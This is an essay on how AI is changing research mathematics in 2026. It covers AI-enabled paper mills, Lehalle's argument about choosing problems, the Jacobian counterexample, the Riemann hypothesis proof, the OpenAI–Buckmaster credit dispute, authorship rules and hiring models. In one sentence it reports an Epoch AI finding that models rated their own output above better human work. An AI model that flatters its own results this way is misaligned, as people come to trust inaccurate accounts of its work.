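Paper mills are businesses that write fake research papers and sell the authorship to scientists. Their papers make up at least 2% of submissions across the sciences, according to an estimate cited in *A new type of paper mill* (Dolores-Cuenca, 2026). Dolores-Cuenca, a postdoc at Yonsei University, warns that AI could enable a mill to produce correct papers. One program would pick out important questions, another would try to answer them, and a third would formalize the successful proofs to catch mistakes. The mill would need to solve only a small percentage of the questions, and could sell each resulting paper to a mathematician.

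Some of the experts Dolores-Cuenca consulted thought this plausible within a few years and could not suggest how journals would detect it. Referees do not check whether the author did the work or even understands it. An AI detector would not help, because the buyer can rewrite the text. Requiring formal proofs would make things worse, since the mill's papers would pass easily and honest authors' papers might not. An examination like the one Weinreich proposes for co-owners would expose a buyer who had not studied the paper, but it takes far longer than refereeing. A conference talk is a less reliable test, because someone who is nervous or speaking a foreign language can give a poor talk about their own theorem.

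The paper mill would have trouble finding customers if anyone could produce the same papers themselves. At the estimated cost of OpenAI's October results, a dishonest mathematician with access to a good enough model hardly needs to pay a mill. This makes little difference to journals, which either way receive a correct paper from somebody who may not understand it.

### Companies that don't need journals

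AI companies can also bypass journals. OpenAI posted its 722 manuscripts itself, and Levent Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on his own website. A company gets publicity from the announcement and can establish priority with a dated file, so it gains little by waiting a year for a referee.

OpenAI bypassed the journals with its October release of 722 papers, but they could not have handled that many. At Greiffenhagen's average refereeing time, reviewing the papers would take one person three to four years of full-time work. Under arXiv's cap, a single submitter would need 30 years to post them.

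Volunteers have started on that work, but much of it remains. On 24 October Tao announced a public repository where mathematicians can annotate and revise OpenAI's papers, sorted by specialty. Torres (2026) reports in *No. 031* of the newsletter The Hallway Track that its purpose is to fix incomplete citations and unclear proofs in results that have had no formal peer review. Authors normally have to fix such faults themselves before a journal publishes their paper, but OpenAI has already announced its results and is not obliged to answer a referee.

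The same newsletter describes a $15 million programme at the Simons Foundation, a private funder of science, to help mathematicians adapt. Anthropic and OpenAI are contributing money, tools and computing. The programme will pay for workshops on standards for evaluating AI and give researchers access to the companies' models. That access will probably lead to more papers. The companies could ease the load on journals by paying mathematicians to referee and revise what their systems produce.

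## Whether choosing problems and understanding proofs will remain human work

Mathematicians who expect AI to do most of the proving usually say that people will still choose the problems and understand the proofs. People still did most of both in 2026, but that does not show that machines can't do either.

### What a paper contains besides a theorem

Lehalle gives the most detailed argument that choosing problems belongs to people. He points out that authors usually have to persuade readers that their problem is worth solving and their angle on it is useful, because most papers do not settle a question that the profession already agrees is important. Lehalle calls this choice of problem and angle the paper's "intension", a term from logic. A good paper also sets out its chain of reasoning so that readers can see which links are weak and which they can reuse. A weak link is a step that stops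 the result from being stronger, so other people should try to improve that step.

His example of a theorem that can be understood in two ways is Pythagoras's theorem, that a² + b² = c² for a right-angled triangle with shorter sides a and b and longest side c. One proof arranges four copies of the triangle in two ways inside a square with sides of length a + b. One arrangement leaves a tilted square of area c² uncovered, and the other leaves two squares of areas a² and b². The triangles cover the same total area both times, so the uncovered areas must be equal.

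The other proof uses similar triangles, which have the same shape but can differ in size:

1. Draw a line from the right angle that meets the longest side at a right angle. It cuts that side into lengths d and e, so d + e = c, and cuts the triangle into two smaller ones.
2. Both small triangles have the same angles as the original, so all three are similar.
3. Comparing their sides gives a² = cd and b² = ce.
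4. Adding these gives a² + b² = c(d + e) = c².

Step 2 is a weak link in Lehalle's sense because it fails on a sphere, where two triangles with the same angles always have the same size, and the theorem fails there too. Step 3 is reusable because setting d to 1 makes a the square root of c, which gives a way to construct square roots with a ruler and compass. A proof assistant would accept either proof.

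A program can expand a proof by replacing every lemma with the steps that prove it. Lehalle shows that two proofs built on different ideas can expand into the same elementary steps. The expanded version is still correct, but it may have lost the ideas that made the proof worth reading.

Lehalle worries about what happens when AI supplies the chain of reasoning too. Somebody could state a theorem, ask for any valid argument and get "the weakest possible proof of this theorem", he writes, "and nobody will know it". Building such a chain used to take so much work that a plausible proof was a sign of serious thought about the problem. He wants editors to require a description of the weak and reusable links, and referees to check that nobody could easily improve the weak ones. That would make papers more useful but give overworked referees another job, and an AI system could also write the description.

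### Whether free proofs need people to ask the questions

Lehalle argues that if proofs take no effort, "the incentive to prove vanishes" unless people choose which problems are worth stating. He compares this to a paradox described by the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz. If market prices reflected all available information, nobody could profit from gathering information, so nobody would gather it, and prices could not reflect it.

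The comparison doesn't really work, because information in the market costs money and earns nothing, while the proof in Lehalle's case is free. Even a slight use for the proof is therefore reason enough to ask for it. An engineer who needs to know whether an algorithm always finishes, for example, would still want one. People would lose the reward for being able to supply proofs, which is bad for those who make a living that way but does not stop proofs from appearing.

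Somebody or something has to choose which true statements are worth pursuing, because there are infinitely many and nearly all of them are dull. Lehalle thinks it must be a person, because worthwhile new problems come from outside what mathematicians have already formalized, for instance when an engineer tries to describe a real machine in mathematical terms. But language models also train on engineering papers, so they aren't confined to formal mathematics.

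He argues that even if a system looked for problems in some area by itself, the choice would still belong to the people who built it and pointed it at that area. By that standard, a student's first conjecture belongs to the supervisor who suggested the topic. The standard makes his claim true whatever AI turns out to do, so a young mathematician can't use the claim to judge whether anyone will need help choosing problems.

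Lehalle's claim about what has happened so far is better supported. AI's famous successes answered questions that people had already declared important. He adds that mathematicians chose problems like Navier–Stokes partly because they expected to learn a lot by working toward a solution, and that a Lean file alone does not teach them those things.

### How well AI chooses problems

There is little direct evidence about AI's taste in problems. Writing from a student's point of view, Panidapu observes in *A New Consciousness of Mathematics* that the usual benchmarks don't test taste, because they give the model a well-posed question whose terms people have already worked out. Jiang and colleagues still list generating conjectures and concepts among five priorities for future research.

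Machines have helped people form conjectures for some time. Yang-Hui He of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences told Manon Bischoff, for *Can AI make mathematics more human?*, that in 2017 he trained a very simple neural network on data about Calabi–Yau manifolds, geometric objects that matter in string theory. He was surprised by how accurately it predicted some of their properties. He then spent years asking mathematicians in different fields whether they had data that might contain a hidden pattern. He thinks AI can already generate hypotheses and that proving important theorems is the next step, but that people are still indispensable for deciding "what is interesting and why".

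The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is better evidence that AI can find an angle. Levent Alpöge had meant to work on the problem since he was a student, and he steered Claude towards a setting that resembled a simpler one he already understood. The argument needed a chain of theta lifts, each of which turns one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested making the chain about √X links long, where X is the length of the sum over primes they wanted to control. Fukui notes how much this suggestion struck Alpöge. In Lehalle's terms, Alpöge chose the problem and part of the angle, and Claude contributed a decisive part of the rest.

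*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published by Epoch AI in November 2026, is the closest thing to a broad test of research judgement, though it used the work of Epoch's own staff and not mathematics. None of the six recent models tested did any task as well as Epoch expects of an employee. On research tasks they tended to recycle existing ideas, stick with whatever they had tried first and miss which findings mattered most. They also rated their own output above better work by people. A model with these habits would be a poor judge of which conjectures deserve a year of work. It is unclear how far the result applies to mathematics, since the same models are much stronger there than at most office work, but it is a reason not to assume that a model skilled at proving theorems also has good judgement.

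People sometimes choose problems for reasons other than wanting the answer. Tao (2026), in *An experimental AI-math challenge*, proposed using the tenth discriminant problem to explore the arguments in recent work that rules out Landau–Siegel zeroes, which are hypothetical and especially troublesome exceptions to the generalized Riemann hypothesis. The problem asks whether a certain list of nine number systems has a tenth member, and mathematicians have known for decades that it does not. Tao chose it because working on it with AI might help people understand the new arguments. A system that ranked problems by fame or difficulty would not have picked it, though somebody could presumably instruct a model to look for questions of this kind.

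### The Jacobian counterexample

On 20 July 2026 Alpöge announced on X that the Jacobian conjecture was false, having found a counterexample with Claude Fable. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* takes its title from his casual post. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that a person, Akhil Mathew, had prompted the question. The paper's machine check of the counterexample, in the proof assistant Isabelle, is dated 21 July.

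The conjecture concerns maps that take several complex numbers and return equally many, computing each output with a polynomial. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant shows whether such a map can be undone locally. If it is not zero at a point, different inputs close to that point always give different outputs. According to the conjecture, a polynomial map that can be undone locally everywhere can also be undone as a whole, by another polynomial map. Fable's counterexample takes x, y and z and returns these three numbers:

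- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, so the map can be undone locally. But the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give the output (−1/4, 0, 0), so the output does not determine the input. Anyone who can multiply and differentiate polynomials can check this. The conjecture is therefore false for three or more variables, while the two-variable case remained open.

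Nothing in the formula suggests why it works. For a map of this degree, the determinant could have about 1,300 nonconstant terms, all of which must cancel. Each of the three polynomials has at most 120 coefficients to adjust, so a blind search would almost certainly have failed.

Tao explained the counterexample on his blog What's new the day after the announcement, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). Others had already explained it in geometric terms, and Tao wanted a version with little algebraic geometry and as few "miracles" as possible. He starts by multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one, which gives a cubic. The cubic (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) can arise in three ways, because any of its three factors could have been the linear one, so the product alone doesn't determine the original pair.

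The two polynomials can, however, be recovered locally from their product. Suppose the pair was t − 1 and (t − 2)(t − 3), and somebody changes both polynomials very slightly. The product now has roots near 1, 2 and 3, and the one near 1 must still belong to the linear polynomial. Multiplication can therefore be undone locally but not as a whole, a combination the conjecture ruled out.

The remaining step is to turn this into a map from three numbers to three numbers. A linear and a quadratic polynomial have five coefficients between them, while a cubic has four. Tao imposes a condition that prevents the two polynomials from sharing a root. The same condition rules out doubling one and halving the other, which would leave their product unchanged. This leaves four dimensions on each side, and fixing one coefficient of the cubic reduces each to three.

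The pairs that meet both conditions form a set that looks nothing like ordinary three-dimensional space, but, surprisingly, polynomial formulas convert one into the other. Tao proves this by calculation and admits that he has no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation" for it. In ordinary coordinates, his map is essentially Fable's formula. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen took a different approach in *Jacobian Conjecture*. They explained which combinations of x, y and z appear in the formula, but could not explain the numbers in front of them.

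Tao's disclosure of AI help is narrower than Weinreich suggests. Tao said he used a chatbot to discuss various aspects of the problem and to confirm several of the calculations, which leaves open who or what first thought of multiplying polynomials. But he chose how to present the argument and could say exactly which part still puzzled him, neither of which Weinreich's chess novice could do.

### Reading the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

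The Jacobian counterexample fits on three lines. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is among the longest arguments anyone has produced. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge later admitted his figure of 250,000 pages was a joke and that the real length was about 60,000. Reading that many pages at 20 a day would take more than eight years.

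On the day of the release, Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three new results by how well people had digested them. All three had involved heavy use of AI. The first was a readable paper showing that solutions of the Euler equations, which describe frictionless fluids, can break down even without an external force. The second was the same result for Navier–Stokes, where the strategy was clear but somebody still had to write the proof up properly. The Riemann hypothesis came last, and Tao expected it to take some time to digest, but he noted that people at least had a human author to ask.

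The first guides appeared almost immediately. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated online map of the Lean code, divides the argument into three steps:

1. Take certain weighted sums over the primes up to x. For arbitrarily large values of Y, these sums never rise much above the square root of x anywhere between x = Y and x = Y^(3/2).
2. If the zeta function had a zero to the right of the critical line, the sums would have to break that bound somewhere. So it has no zeros there.
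3. The zeta function has a symmetry that pairs zeros to the left of the line with zeros to the right, apart from the well-understood series. So there are no others on the left either.

Specialists already knew how to do the second and third steps. Nearly all the difficulty is in the first, which uses the long chains of theta lifts and much other modern number theory.

Rubinstein wrote a guide with the help of Claude, Codex and Gemini. It grew from 164 pages on 21 November to 265 the next day. It presents the argument in the style of classical analysis and shows that the hypothesis follows from one main inequality and two other estimates. It proves the two estimates from known theorems, but reduces the main inequality to thirteen further hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. It also works through the simplest case in full and lists the published results that the Lean proof uses.

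Other people were working just as quickly. *Pruned or Rewritten?* (2026), which traces how the Lean code changed between versions, cites an exposition by Zhuk that had reached "edition 9.0" by 23 November. On 2 December Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, gave a short derivation that needs only a one-sided average of a sum over primes, sampled at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81 and so on. But Holtz does not derive the arithmetic bound that everything else depends on.

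Rubinstein and Holtz therefore both explain how the Riemann hypothesis follows from the hard estimate, but leave the estimate to the Lean proof. As a result, people understand the familiar part of the proof much better than the new part, which presumably contains most of the ideas worth learning. The theorem is not in doubt, since the kernels accepted the whole argument.

Many mathematicians want to understand the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. On 1 December hundreds of people crowded into the main lecture theatre of Cambridge's mathematics department to hear Jack Thorne talk about it, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. But few of them can hope to follow all of it. Torres reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, and that Scott Aaronson expects distilling its ideas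 to take years.

### What people mean when they say AI can't explain

People who say AI can't explain mathematics may be making any of three claims, which need different evidence: that it explains badly now, that it will never explain well, or that an explanation doesn't count until a person understands it.

First Proof's grades for exposition show that AI systems now often, but not always, explain their work badly. In its third batch, two thirds of ProofCouncil's solutions did not receive a negative score. Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) set up the repository *oai-math-revised* to revise OpenAI's papers because the originals "can be difficult to understand".

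The claim that AI will never explain well is much harder to defend. Dana Moshkovitz relied on Astra to make sense of the Unique Games paper. Tao found a chatbot useful for the Jacobian counterexample, and Rubinstein used three AI systems to write a guide to a proof that nobody had yet explained. In each case an expert asked the questions and judged the answers, so these examples show that AI can help an expert towards an explanation but don't show that it can write a good one by itself.

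AI may improve more slowly at explanations than at proofs, because no program can reliably check during training whether a reader has understood. Panidapu reports that at a Stanford symposium in May Tao called digestion "subjective and human-paced". Training models to explain well is therefore harder but still possible, since developers can also use people's judgements. Grades like First Proof's are an imperfect guide here too, because they record what experts thought of a text and not what readers could do after reading it.

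Thurston essentially held that an explanation doesn't count until a person understands it. This is a claim about what mathematics is for, so no improvement in AI could refute it. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026), who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, likewise treats human understanding as the true goal and proofs as a proxy for it. Anyone who agrees will always want people to understand mathematics, but this does not guarantee that people will do the explaining. If a machine became the best teacher available, people would still have to learn mathematics, but they might not have to write the textbooks.

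### Whether people need to understand a proof to use it

Number theorists can now use the Riemann hypothesis without having read Alpöge's code, but people have needed to understand proofs to reuse the ideas in them. Soon after OpenAI's counterexample to Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, Will Sawin refined it and gave an explicit bound, as Panidapu reports, and others applied its ideas to the sum-product problem. Weinreich counts tens of follow-up papers within a week of the Jacobian counterexample, though AI helped write many of them.

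It is less clear that this will last. Luke Sernau's team and Claude shortened the Riemann proof before any mathematician had read it through, so people can already use AI to improve a proof that none of them fully understands. Applying an idea to a new problem may be harder, but AI systems have already done so with people's ideas, as in the unit-distance counterexample. There is no obvious reason they could not do the same with ideas from another machine's proof.

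If so, the practical case for human understanding will weaken as the models improve, and mathematicians will have to rely more on the argument that understanding is worth having for its own sake. Yang-Hui He finds this easy to accept. He told Bischoff that he doesn't need to prove the theorems himself, and compared mathematics to Bach's music, which he can listen to all day without having composed it. The comparison supports the idea that people can enjoy mathematics they did not create. But Bach can move a listener who has never had a music lesson, whereas following even Rubinstein's unfinished guide takes years of study.

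## Who gets credit when a machine finds the proof

A mathematician who publishes a paper has usually found the main idea, understood the proof, answered for any mistakes and received the reward. When AI finds the proof, these roles can fall to different people, and some to nobody. The most bitter quarrel about this so far began on 8 September 2026, when OpenAI announced its result on the Navier–Stokes equations.

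### What OpenAI proved

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers its prize for a proof of any one of four statements, A to D. In A and B, a fluid with no outside force on it keeps moving smoothly for ever. In C and D, the motion can break down, and a smooth outside force is allowed. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports a proof of C and D. In this proof, the fluid starts at rest, a smooth force acts on it, and it forms a vortex that spirals inwards and becomes long and thin. The fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time, although its energy stays finite. The hard part was making the fluid's own motion cause the breakdown. Several terms in the equations become enormous, but they cancel so precisely that the remaining force is smooth.

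OpenAI's staff made important decisions during the work. On 1 September they heard rumours that somebody had resolved two of the Clay problems, and they set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. They gave different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem to different groups of agents. They also assigned some easier problems, and nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to prove that solutions of the frictionless Euler equations can break down without outside force. The staff then moved agents from the other Clay problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler proof, and used the company's programming tool, Codex, to pass the best ideas between groups. The agents finished on 5 September, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalize and verify the proof. OpenAI released the written proof and the Lean code but not the model, and said it did not intend to claim the prize.

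### The dispute with Buckmaster and Alpöge

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge had been working privately on closely related problems, using Claude, Codex and other models. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026), they obtained their main result on 15 August. It shows that solutions of the Euler equations can break down under a smooth external force. They were still trying to turn the AI-generated argument into a readable paper when rumours about their work began to spread. They released the paper shortly before OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster apologized for the writing, saying outside pressure had forced them to rush it.

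OpenAI denies all the allegations about the origins of its proof, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. Buckmaster alleges that the company concentrated on the often-ignored version with an outside force only after it learned what he and Alpöge were doing. OpenAI agrees that a rumour prompted its effort and turned out to be about the pair, but maintains that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of their work before its release. It also points out that the proofs differ significantly, and that its own Euler result needs no force while theirs does. These differences are good evidence against copying, but weaker evidence against a hint, because a suggestion to try a smooth force would not show in the finished proof.

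The two sides also give different accounts of their private conversations about authorship, The Pioneer notes. On 6 September Buckmaster spoke by telephone with Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics team. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI offered him sole authorship for the Navier–Stokes result and that Bubeck twice proposed leaving Alpöge out because he worked at Anthropic. OpenAI says it believed Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved Navier–Stokes too, so it offered to release the results together and recognize the pair's priority. It now recognizes their priority on the Euler equations with a force. Outsiders can't tell whose account of the call is right, but if Buckmaster's is, OpenAI offered him authorship of a proof he had neither found nor read.

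Buckmaster and Alpöge had also put their drafts into an OpenAI product. OpenAI says that nobody looked up their data to solve the problem. It says de-identified data from their use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it "cannot rule out" this. Buckmaster says he doesn't know whether OpenAI used their data and that he isn't accusing anyone. The episode raises the question of whether researchers can safely use these companies' tools for unpublished work, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

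Two days after the announcement, the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) praised the result as a milestone but left the questions of authorship open. The society also worried that mathematicians in general had no access to the model. A newer proof, which needs no external force, goes further than OpenAI's theorem but does not settle who deserves credit for the September result.

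### The Fields medallists' declaration

On 11 September, 25 Fields medallists published a joint response after a week of discussions (Tao, 2026, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*). They argue that solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insight, which other mathematicians would then discuss, simplify and eventually put into textbooks. AI companies now solve such problems as a benchmark and often rush to announce the solutions without a proper write-up or citations of earlier work. The medallists think this raises "severe attribution and plagiarism questions". They accept that AI could speed up real mathematical understanding, and they don't propose any rules for authorship.

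More than 7,000 people had signed within a week, according to Proofs and Prompts. Tao's signature drew particular attention. Howlett recalls in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline* that Tao had been optimistic about AI for years and had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI only a few months earlier.

Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, agreed with much of the declaration but declined to sign. The declaration describes problem-solving as only a means to understanding. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) replies that many mathematicians, himself included, mainly want to solve problems and value understanding because it helps them do so. He didn't want to tell them that their temperament was wrong. He also disclosed that OpenAI had given him free and early access to some models but had never paid him. His objection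 matters for credit because, if solutions are only a means to understanding, someone who gets one from a machine without understanding it has achieved almost nothing. On Gowers's view, the solution is still worth something, though it remains unclear who should get the credit.

### The Advisory Group

OpenAI then approached several mathematicians about setting up an external advisory board. The mathematicians decided to create an independent body instead, and on 21 September they announced the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Its nine members include Martin Hairer, who signed the medallists' declaration, and Gowers, who did not. They are unpaid, and Hairer (2026) writes in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that they have signed nothing that limits what they can say in public, apart from ordinary confidentiality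 requirements.

On the day the group launched, OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* revealed that the new model had resolved more than 100 other long-standing problems. For its first task, the group asked mathematicians how the company should release the solutions, and got more than 600 replies. It published its advice eight days later. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (AGMAI, 2026) begins by asking companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use, and to release any significant results they still produce this way as soon as possible.

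If a mathematician fully understands a proof found by a company's model and takes responsibility for it, that person should post a preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks. If nobody does, the company should publish the proof with the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. It should also report how many problems of similar difficulty the model failed to solve, formalize the proof as far as possible, and help pay for the work of understanding it. Existing non-profit institutions should decide how to spend that money, so that companies don't direct the research.

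OpenAI followed some of this advice in its October release. It disclosed how many problems the model had tried, but published very few of the prompts and provided no Lean code for more than half the papers. The Association for Human Mathematics accused the company of ignoring the advisers' central premise. That complaint is fair about testing the problems on a private model, but not about releasing the results, since the advisers had asked for any results to be released quickly.

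### Who wrote the proof of the Riemann hypothesis?

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how widely an author's roles can be separated. He shares credit for the idea with Claude, which he says in his note chose the length of the chain of theta lifts. A human collaborator who suggested it would certainly have been a co-author.

Nobody yet holds the second role, which is to understand the proof, not even Alpöge or the people who shortened it.

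Alpöge put his name to the announcement, so he is the obvious person to answer for mistakes, but people trust the theorem because of the machine checks, not his name. If somebody did find an error, Alpöge would probably need Claude's help to repair it. He can still answer questions about how he and Claude found the proof, which the machine checks don't show.

The reward goes to Alpöge, who gains a place in the history of mathematics, and to his employer, Anthropic, which gains publicity for its model. Claude can't take up a professorship or use prize money. Luke Sernau's team also deserves some credit, because people are more likely to study its shorter version. Alpöge's note is more informative about credit than a conventional list of authors, because it describes what Claude contributed.

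### One prompt, one proof

Suppose a graduate student types a known conjecture into a model once. A few hours later she has a correct proof and Lean code for it, but she can't explain the argument. The existing rules were written for other situations, and they conflict on what she may do with the proof.

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* assigns credit and responsibility to people, not automated systems. The model therefore cannot be an author, leaving only the student. The authorship clause sets no minimum contribution and does not require her to understand the proof. But another clause makes her solely responsible for the adequacy of the argument and the accuracy of the citations, which she can hardly judge without understanding the proof.

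arXiv has told authors since 2023 not to list AI tools as authors, and it holds everyone who signs a paper responsible for all of its contents. It is unclear whether running Lean counts as checking AI output, as arXiv requires, but a correct proof with real references would almost certainly get through. The journal *Bernoulli* is stricter, since its authors must fully understand what they submit.

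A third approach came from a meeting of 32 mathematicians at Harvard in late October. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) suggests that large groups could list who did what, as laboratory scientists do, using roles such as investigation, validation and writing. If a paper doesn't separate the roles, its authors should collectively understand it in detail. Neither a formal proof nor an AI check relieves them of responsibility for its claims.

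| Rules | Can the student publish under her name? | What else follows |
|---|---|---|
| Leiden Declaration | Yes, and the model can't be an author | She must disclose the tool, credit earlier work and answer for errors |
| arXiv | Yes, if she has checked the proof | She needs an endorsement if she is new to arXiv |
| *Bernoulli* | Only once she fully understands it | She must make it comprehensible and disclose how she used AI |
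| AGMAI, whose advice is for companies | As an ordinary paper, only once she fully understands it | Until then, she could release the proof with the model's name, prompt and cost |
| Harvard CMSA | Alone, only if she understands it in detail; in a group, for a stated role | She gets little credit for being first |

All these rules in effect keep the model off the list of authors because it can't take responsibility. They differ mainly on whether the student has to understand the proof. That requirement makes sense for a journal, whose readers need somebody to ask, but less sense for a repository, where the theorem may be useful to someone else while she is still learning what it means. Tao's expert talk and Weinreich's co-ownership scheme would both let her earn her place as an author later. The journal would struggle to enforce its rule without a test of this kind, since a model can also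 write her a convincing explanation.

The Harvard CMSA report goes furthest in changing what mathematicians are rewarded for. It recommends that they value the first proof less, especially when anyone could easily get it from an AI tool. Suppose a second student has spent two years proving the same theorem by hand and finishes a week later. Under the usual priority rules, she loses most of the credit to the first student, who used a single prompt. The report would have departments value the expertise she gained from an independent proof, or even from partial progress, when AI has produced overlapping work. It would also credit a third person who turned the machine's proof of an important theorem into readable mathematics, so the first student would probably get the least credit of the three.

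This seems fairer than priority, but it requires a committee to judge how easily AI could have found a proof, which is difficult years later, when the models have changed. The second student would also have to convince the committee that she worked independently, and a dated draft would not show that she wrote it without AI.

### Earlier work that the model did not cite

Training adjusts billions of numbers in a model so that the model gets better at predicting text. This process does not normally record which paper supplied which idea, so when the model later uses an idea, somebody has to search for the source. The Leiden Declaration asks authors to make this effort and to state explicitly when they can't attribute an idea satisfactorily.

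AGMAI sets a more precise standard for companies, which should search the literature for every idea related to those in a proof and cite the papers that first introduced them, even if the model discovered the ideas independently. This avoids disputes over whether the model rediscovered an idea, which a company can rarely show because the idea was probably in the training data. Mathematicians follow the same convention when they learn that somebody else had their idea first.

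A citation may still not be enough. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper cites work by Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng, but the European Mathematical Society felt it important to explain that the solution follows a strategy closely related to theirs, which readers would not learn from the reference list. Buckmaster gave fuller credit when discussing his own results, saying that the basic idea came from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa and that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal. When a company announces that its model has solved a famous problem, readers can easily overlook the people who invented the method, and a statement like Buckmaster's makes their contribution clearer than a numbered reference does.

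The Harvard CMSA report also recommends that new explanations of a result should cite the earlier ones, while papers that only use the result should cite whichever reference will help readers most. The aim is to reward good exposition. But the original paper would get fewer citations, so departments that count citations would have to find another way to recognize who had the idea.

None of these rules can protect unpublished work. If a model improved because somebody typed a draft into it, a later user who benefits from the idea has no paper to find and no way of knowing whose idea it was. The Leiden Declaration asks professional societies to draw up licences that keep authors' material out of training data unless they consent. Its proposal, an opt-out in publishing agreements, would not cover a draft typed into a company's tool. Researchers who share drafts this way depend on the company's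 terms and on the company keeping to them.

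## How hiring, training and professional identity are changing

Authorship rules matter most to people without a permanent job. A postdoc (a researcher on a short contract after the doctorate) may have little to show a hiring committee besides credit for a theorem, whereas a tenured professor can lose that credit and keep their job.

### Why papers are weaker evidence of ability

When few people other than experts could write a mathematics paper, departments could treat one as evidence of expertise. Daniel Litt, whom Hadari and Koberda cite, says that institutions now have to judge mathematical progress and expertise separately. At the July congress in Philadelphia, Alex Kontorovich gave the example of a model that gets 1,000 problems and solves 1% of them, as recorded in Quanta Magazine's *What Is Math For in the Age of AI?* (2026). That makes ten good papers a year, which he called a fantastic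 career in mathematics, but the person who entered the problems may not understand any of the papers.

In *Game theory of academic effort and hiring in the age of AI*, Pal and Park (2026) model how AI affects hiring. Applicants have high, medium or low potential. Those with high or medium potential choose between deep study, which always produces understanding, and shallow study with AI, which never does. High-potential applicants write many papers either way, but medium-potential applicants do so only with AI. Low-potential applicants have neither papers nor understanding. The department sees how many papers an applicant has and whether they passed an interview. Applicants who understand their field always pass, while those who lack understanding fail with probability τ.

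Suppose a job is worth W to an applicant, deep study takes extra effort equivalent to δ, and departments hire only people who have many papers and pass an interview. The interview catches an applicant who doesn't understand with probability τ. A high-potential applicant who studies deeply gets W − δ, while one who relies on AI can expect (1 − τ)W. Deep study is worthwhile if W − δ ≥ (1 − τ)W, or τW ≥ δ. In Pal and Park's example, W is 1 and δ is 0.2 for these applicants, so the interview only has to catch one in five of the people who don't understand.

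Even a very accurate interview may not be enough, because the model has several stable outcomes, in each of which nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour. The table applies Pal and Park's example to 1,000 applicants, of whom 300 have high potential, 500 medium and 200 low. The interview catches 90% of those who don't understand.

| Who studies deeply | Whom departments hire | Number hired | Number hired who understand |
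|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Anyone with many papers | 800 | 0 |
| Nobody | Nobody | 0 | 0 |
| High potential only | People with many papers who pass | 350 | 300 |
| High and medium potential | Anyone who passes | 820 | 800 |
| Medium potential only | People with few papers who pass | 520 | 500 |

If departments value papers enough to hire on them alone, everyone studies shallowly and the interview changes nothing. If papers alone aren't enough, the market can still get stuck with nobody studying deeply and nobody being hired, even if departments value understanding highly. Everyone who passes the interview is then lucky, and departments can't tell a single applicant who studied deeply from the rest. In the oddest outcome, departments treat a long list of papers as a sign of shallow study. High-potential applicants can't avoid writing many papers, so they have no reason to study deeply.

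Who gets hired also depends heavily on the interview's accuracy. If it screened out only half of the applicants who don't understand their field, departments that hired applicants who had many papers and passed the interview would take 550 people, 250 of whom would not understand their field.

The model assumes departments can hire as many people as they like, but real departments have few posts to fill. It also assumes that nobody learns anything by working with AI, which Pal and Park acknowledge is a simplification. But the warning about counting papers doesn't depend much on either assumption.

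### How departments could hire instead

Etingof and Gerovitch, both at MIT, made the broadest proposal in October. They want mathematicians to give up what they call "ownership culture", in which standing depends on priority and publication record. Departments would instead look for deep understanding, judgement, vision, good communication and care for a shared mathematical culture. They would assess these qualities through sustained contact with candidates, including talks, discussion, oral examinations, mentoring and joint work. Papers would still count but would no longer be decisive.

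They also suggest new work for mathematicians, such as interpreting what AI finds and repairing and formalizing the existing literature. Axiom Math's work on finite simple groups showed that there is plenty to repair, but hiring committees would have to start rewarding repairs. The sphere-packing dispute showed how little credit the profession gives to people who tidy up a proof after someone else finishes it.

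Etingof and Gerovitch also outline an AI-assisted research lab where people think together and carefully check what AI produces. Such a lab might help with hiring too, because its members would see how their colleagues reason.

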